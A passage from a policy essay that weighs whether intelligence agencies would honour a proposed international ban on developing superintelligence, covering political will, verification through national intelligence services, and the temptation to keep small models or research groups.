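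This prediction is about leaders who mostly do not yet hold the belief. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their agreement does not exist. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft answers that this is often true of a policy "right up until it suddenly isn't", and suggests that a crisis or a near miss might change minds. The belief would also have to survive several changes of leader, because Scher and colleagues think the halt might need to continue for decades. Each new leader would depend on officials who remembered why the ban existed.

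The opposing view is that agencies would find the capability too useful to give up. AI just short of superintelligence could be extremely valuable to a service that breaks into computers and sifts intercepted messages. Nobody knows at what scale the danger begins, so officials could fear superintelligence and still believe their next model was safe. The NSA's reported use of Mythos Preview during the Anthropic dispute is only weak evidence for this view, because the White House apparently tolerated it.

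Suspicion of rivals would add to the temptation. Scher and colleagues expect each of the two powers to assume that the other is hiding chips. Their draft relies on national intelligence services to check, so the agencies that the ban restricts would also supply much of the evidence about whether it was working abroad. An agency that wanted to resume work could emphasize every doubtful report about the rival power, and its own country's leader would find that hard to detect. Agencies can also make a rival suspicious, as the FBI and the US Army did when they misled Moscow about the American germ program.

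The optimistic view is more persuasive for large projects, because an agency can't build a data center with 10,000 chips unless somebody approves the money, and a determined leader can refuse it or ask what it is for. The pessimistic view is more persuasive for things that already exist and cost little to keep, such as a copy of a model or a small research group. An agency that defied a ban would be more likely to keep one of these than to start a large training run.
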